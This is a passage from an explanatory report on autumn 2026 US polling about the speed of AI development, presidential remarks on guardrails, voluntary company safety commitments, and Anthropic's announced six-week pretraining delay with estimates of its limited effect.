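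However, the same polls contain good evidence for a lasting majority. Trump had rejected a slowdown in mid-September, which gave Republicans an obvious reason to do the same. Two to three weeks later, most Republicans in both polls still said AI was moving too fast. Since they were openly disagreeing with their own party's president, they were probably not just giving pollsters a polite answer. It is unclear whether they would keep this view through years of such opposition, and only a minority of Republicans had favored slowing down or stopping on the more demanding CBS question about what companies should do.

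The majority would also be harder to unite behind a policy than a general opinion, because it includes both people who would be satisfied with safety checks and people who want development to end. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to pause AI, said Democrats would call the heads of AI companies before Congress if they won the House. Hearings suit such a broad coalition because, unlike a vote on the bill, they don't require its members to agree first on how much to slow down.

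### Guardrails and a delay

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. He had already conceded in September that guardrails were possible, so this remark was friendlier but changed little in substance. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

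These positions are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters. Quinnipiac's September poll asked about a stronger measure, requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, which 86 percent supported.

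At the end of October, several critics were pressing Anthropic to slow down without waiting for its competitors. Hashim and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who said that Anthropic or OpenAI should stop first and alone, though he accepted that such a pause could not last long. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomed Amodei's proposal for pacing but complained that Amodei seemed unwilling to do it unilaterally. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while planning a record share sale that would speed up the technology. The critics argued about danger and money, and their arguments did not depend on what voters wanted.

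On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, so that the company could improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

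Six weeks is a small fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Delaying one large training run presumably has little effect if researchers can keep working on the methods for it and other companies carry on. The estimate is only as reliable as the model of AI research speedup behind it, but the delay would have to be many times more effective than estimated to postpone those capabilities by even a month.

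Neither Trump's remarks nor Anthropic's delay is evidence that the Journal's poll had an effect. Before the Journal published its figure, Amodei had already argued for slower development and Trump had already signed the accord with AI companies. Politicians and executives also had many other polls that autumn, most with broadly similar results.

No pollster is confirmed to have repeated a pace question in November or December, so it is unknown whether these steps changed anyone's view of how fast AI was moving. YouGov's question for the Economist would be convenient to repeat because it already has results from June and October. With samples like October's, the overall share saying "too quickly" would have to change by about 5 points, and the gap between the parties by about 12, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.
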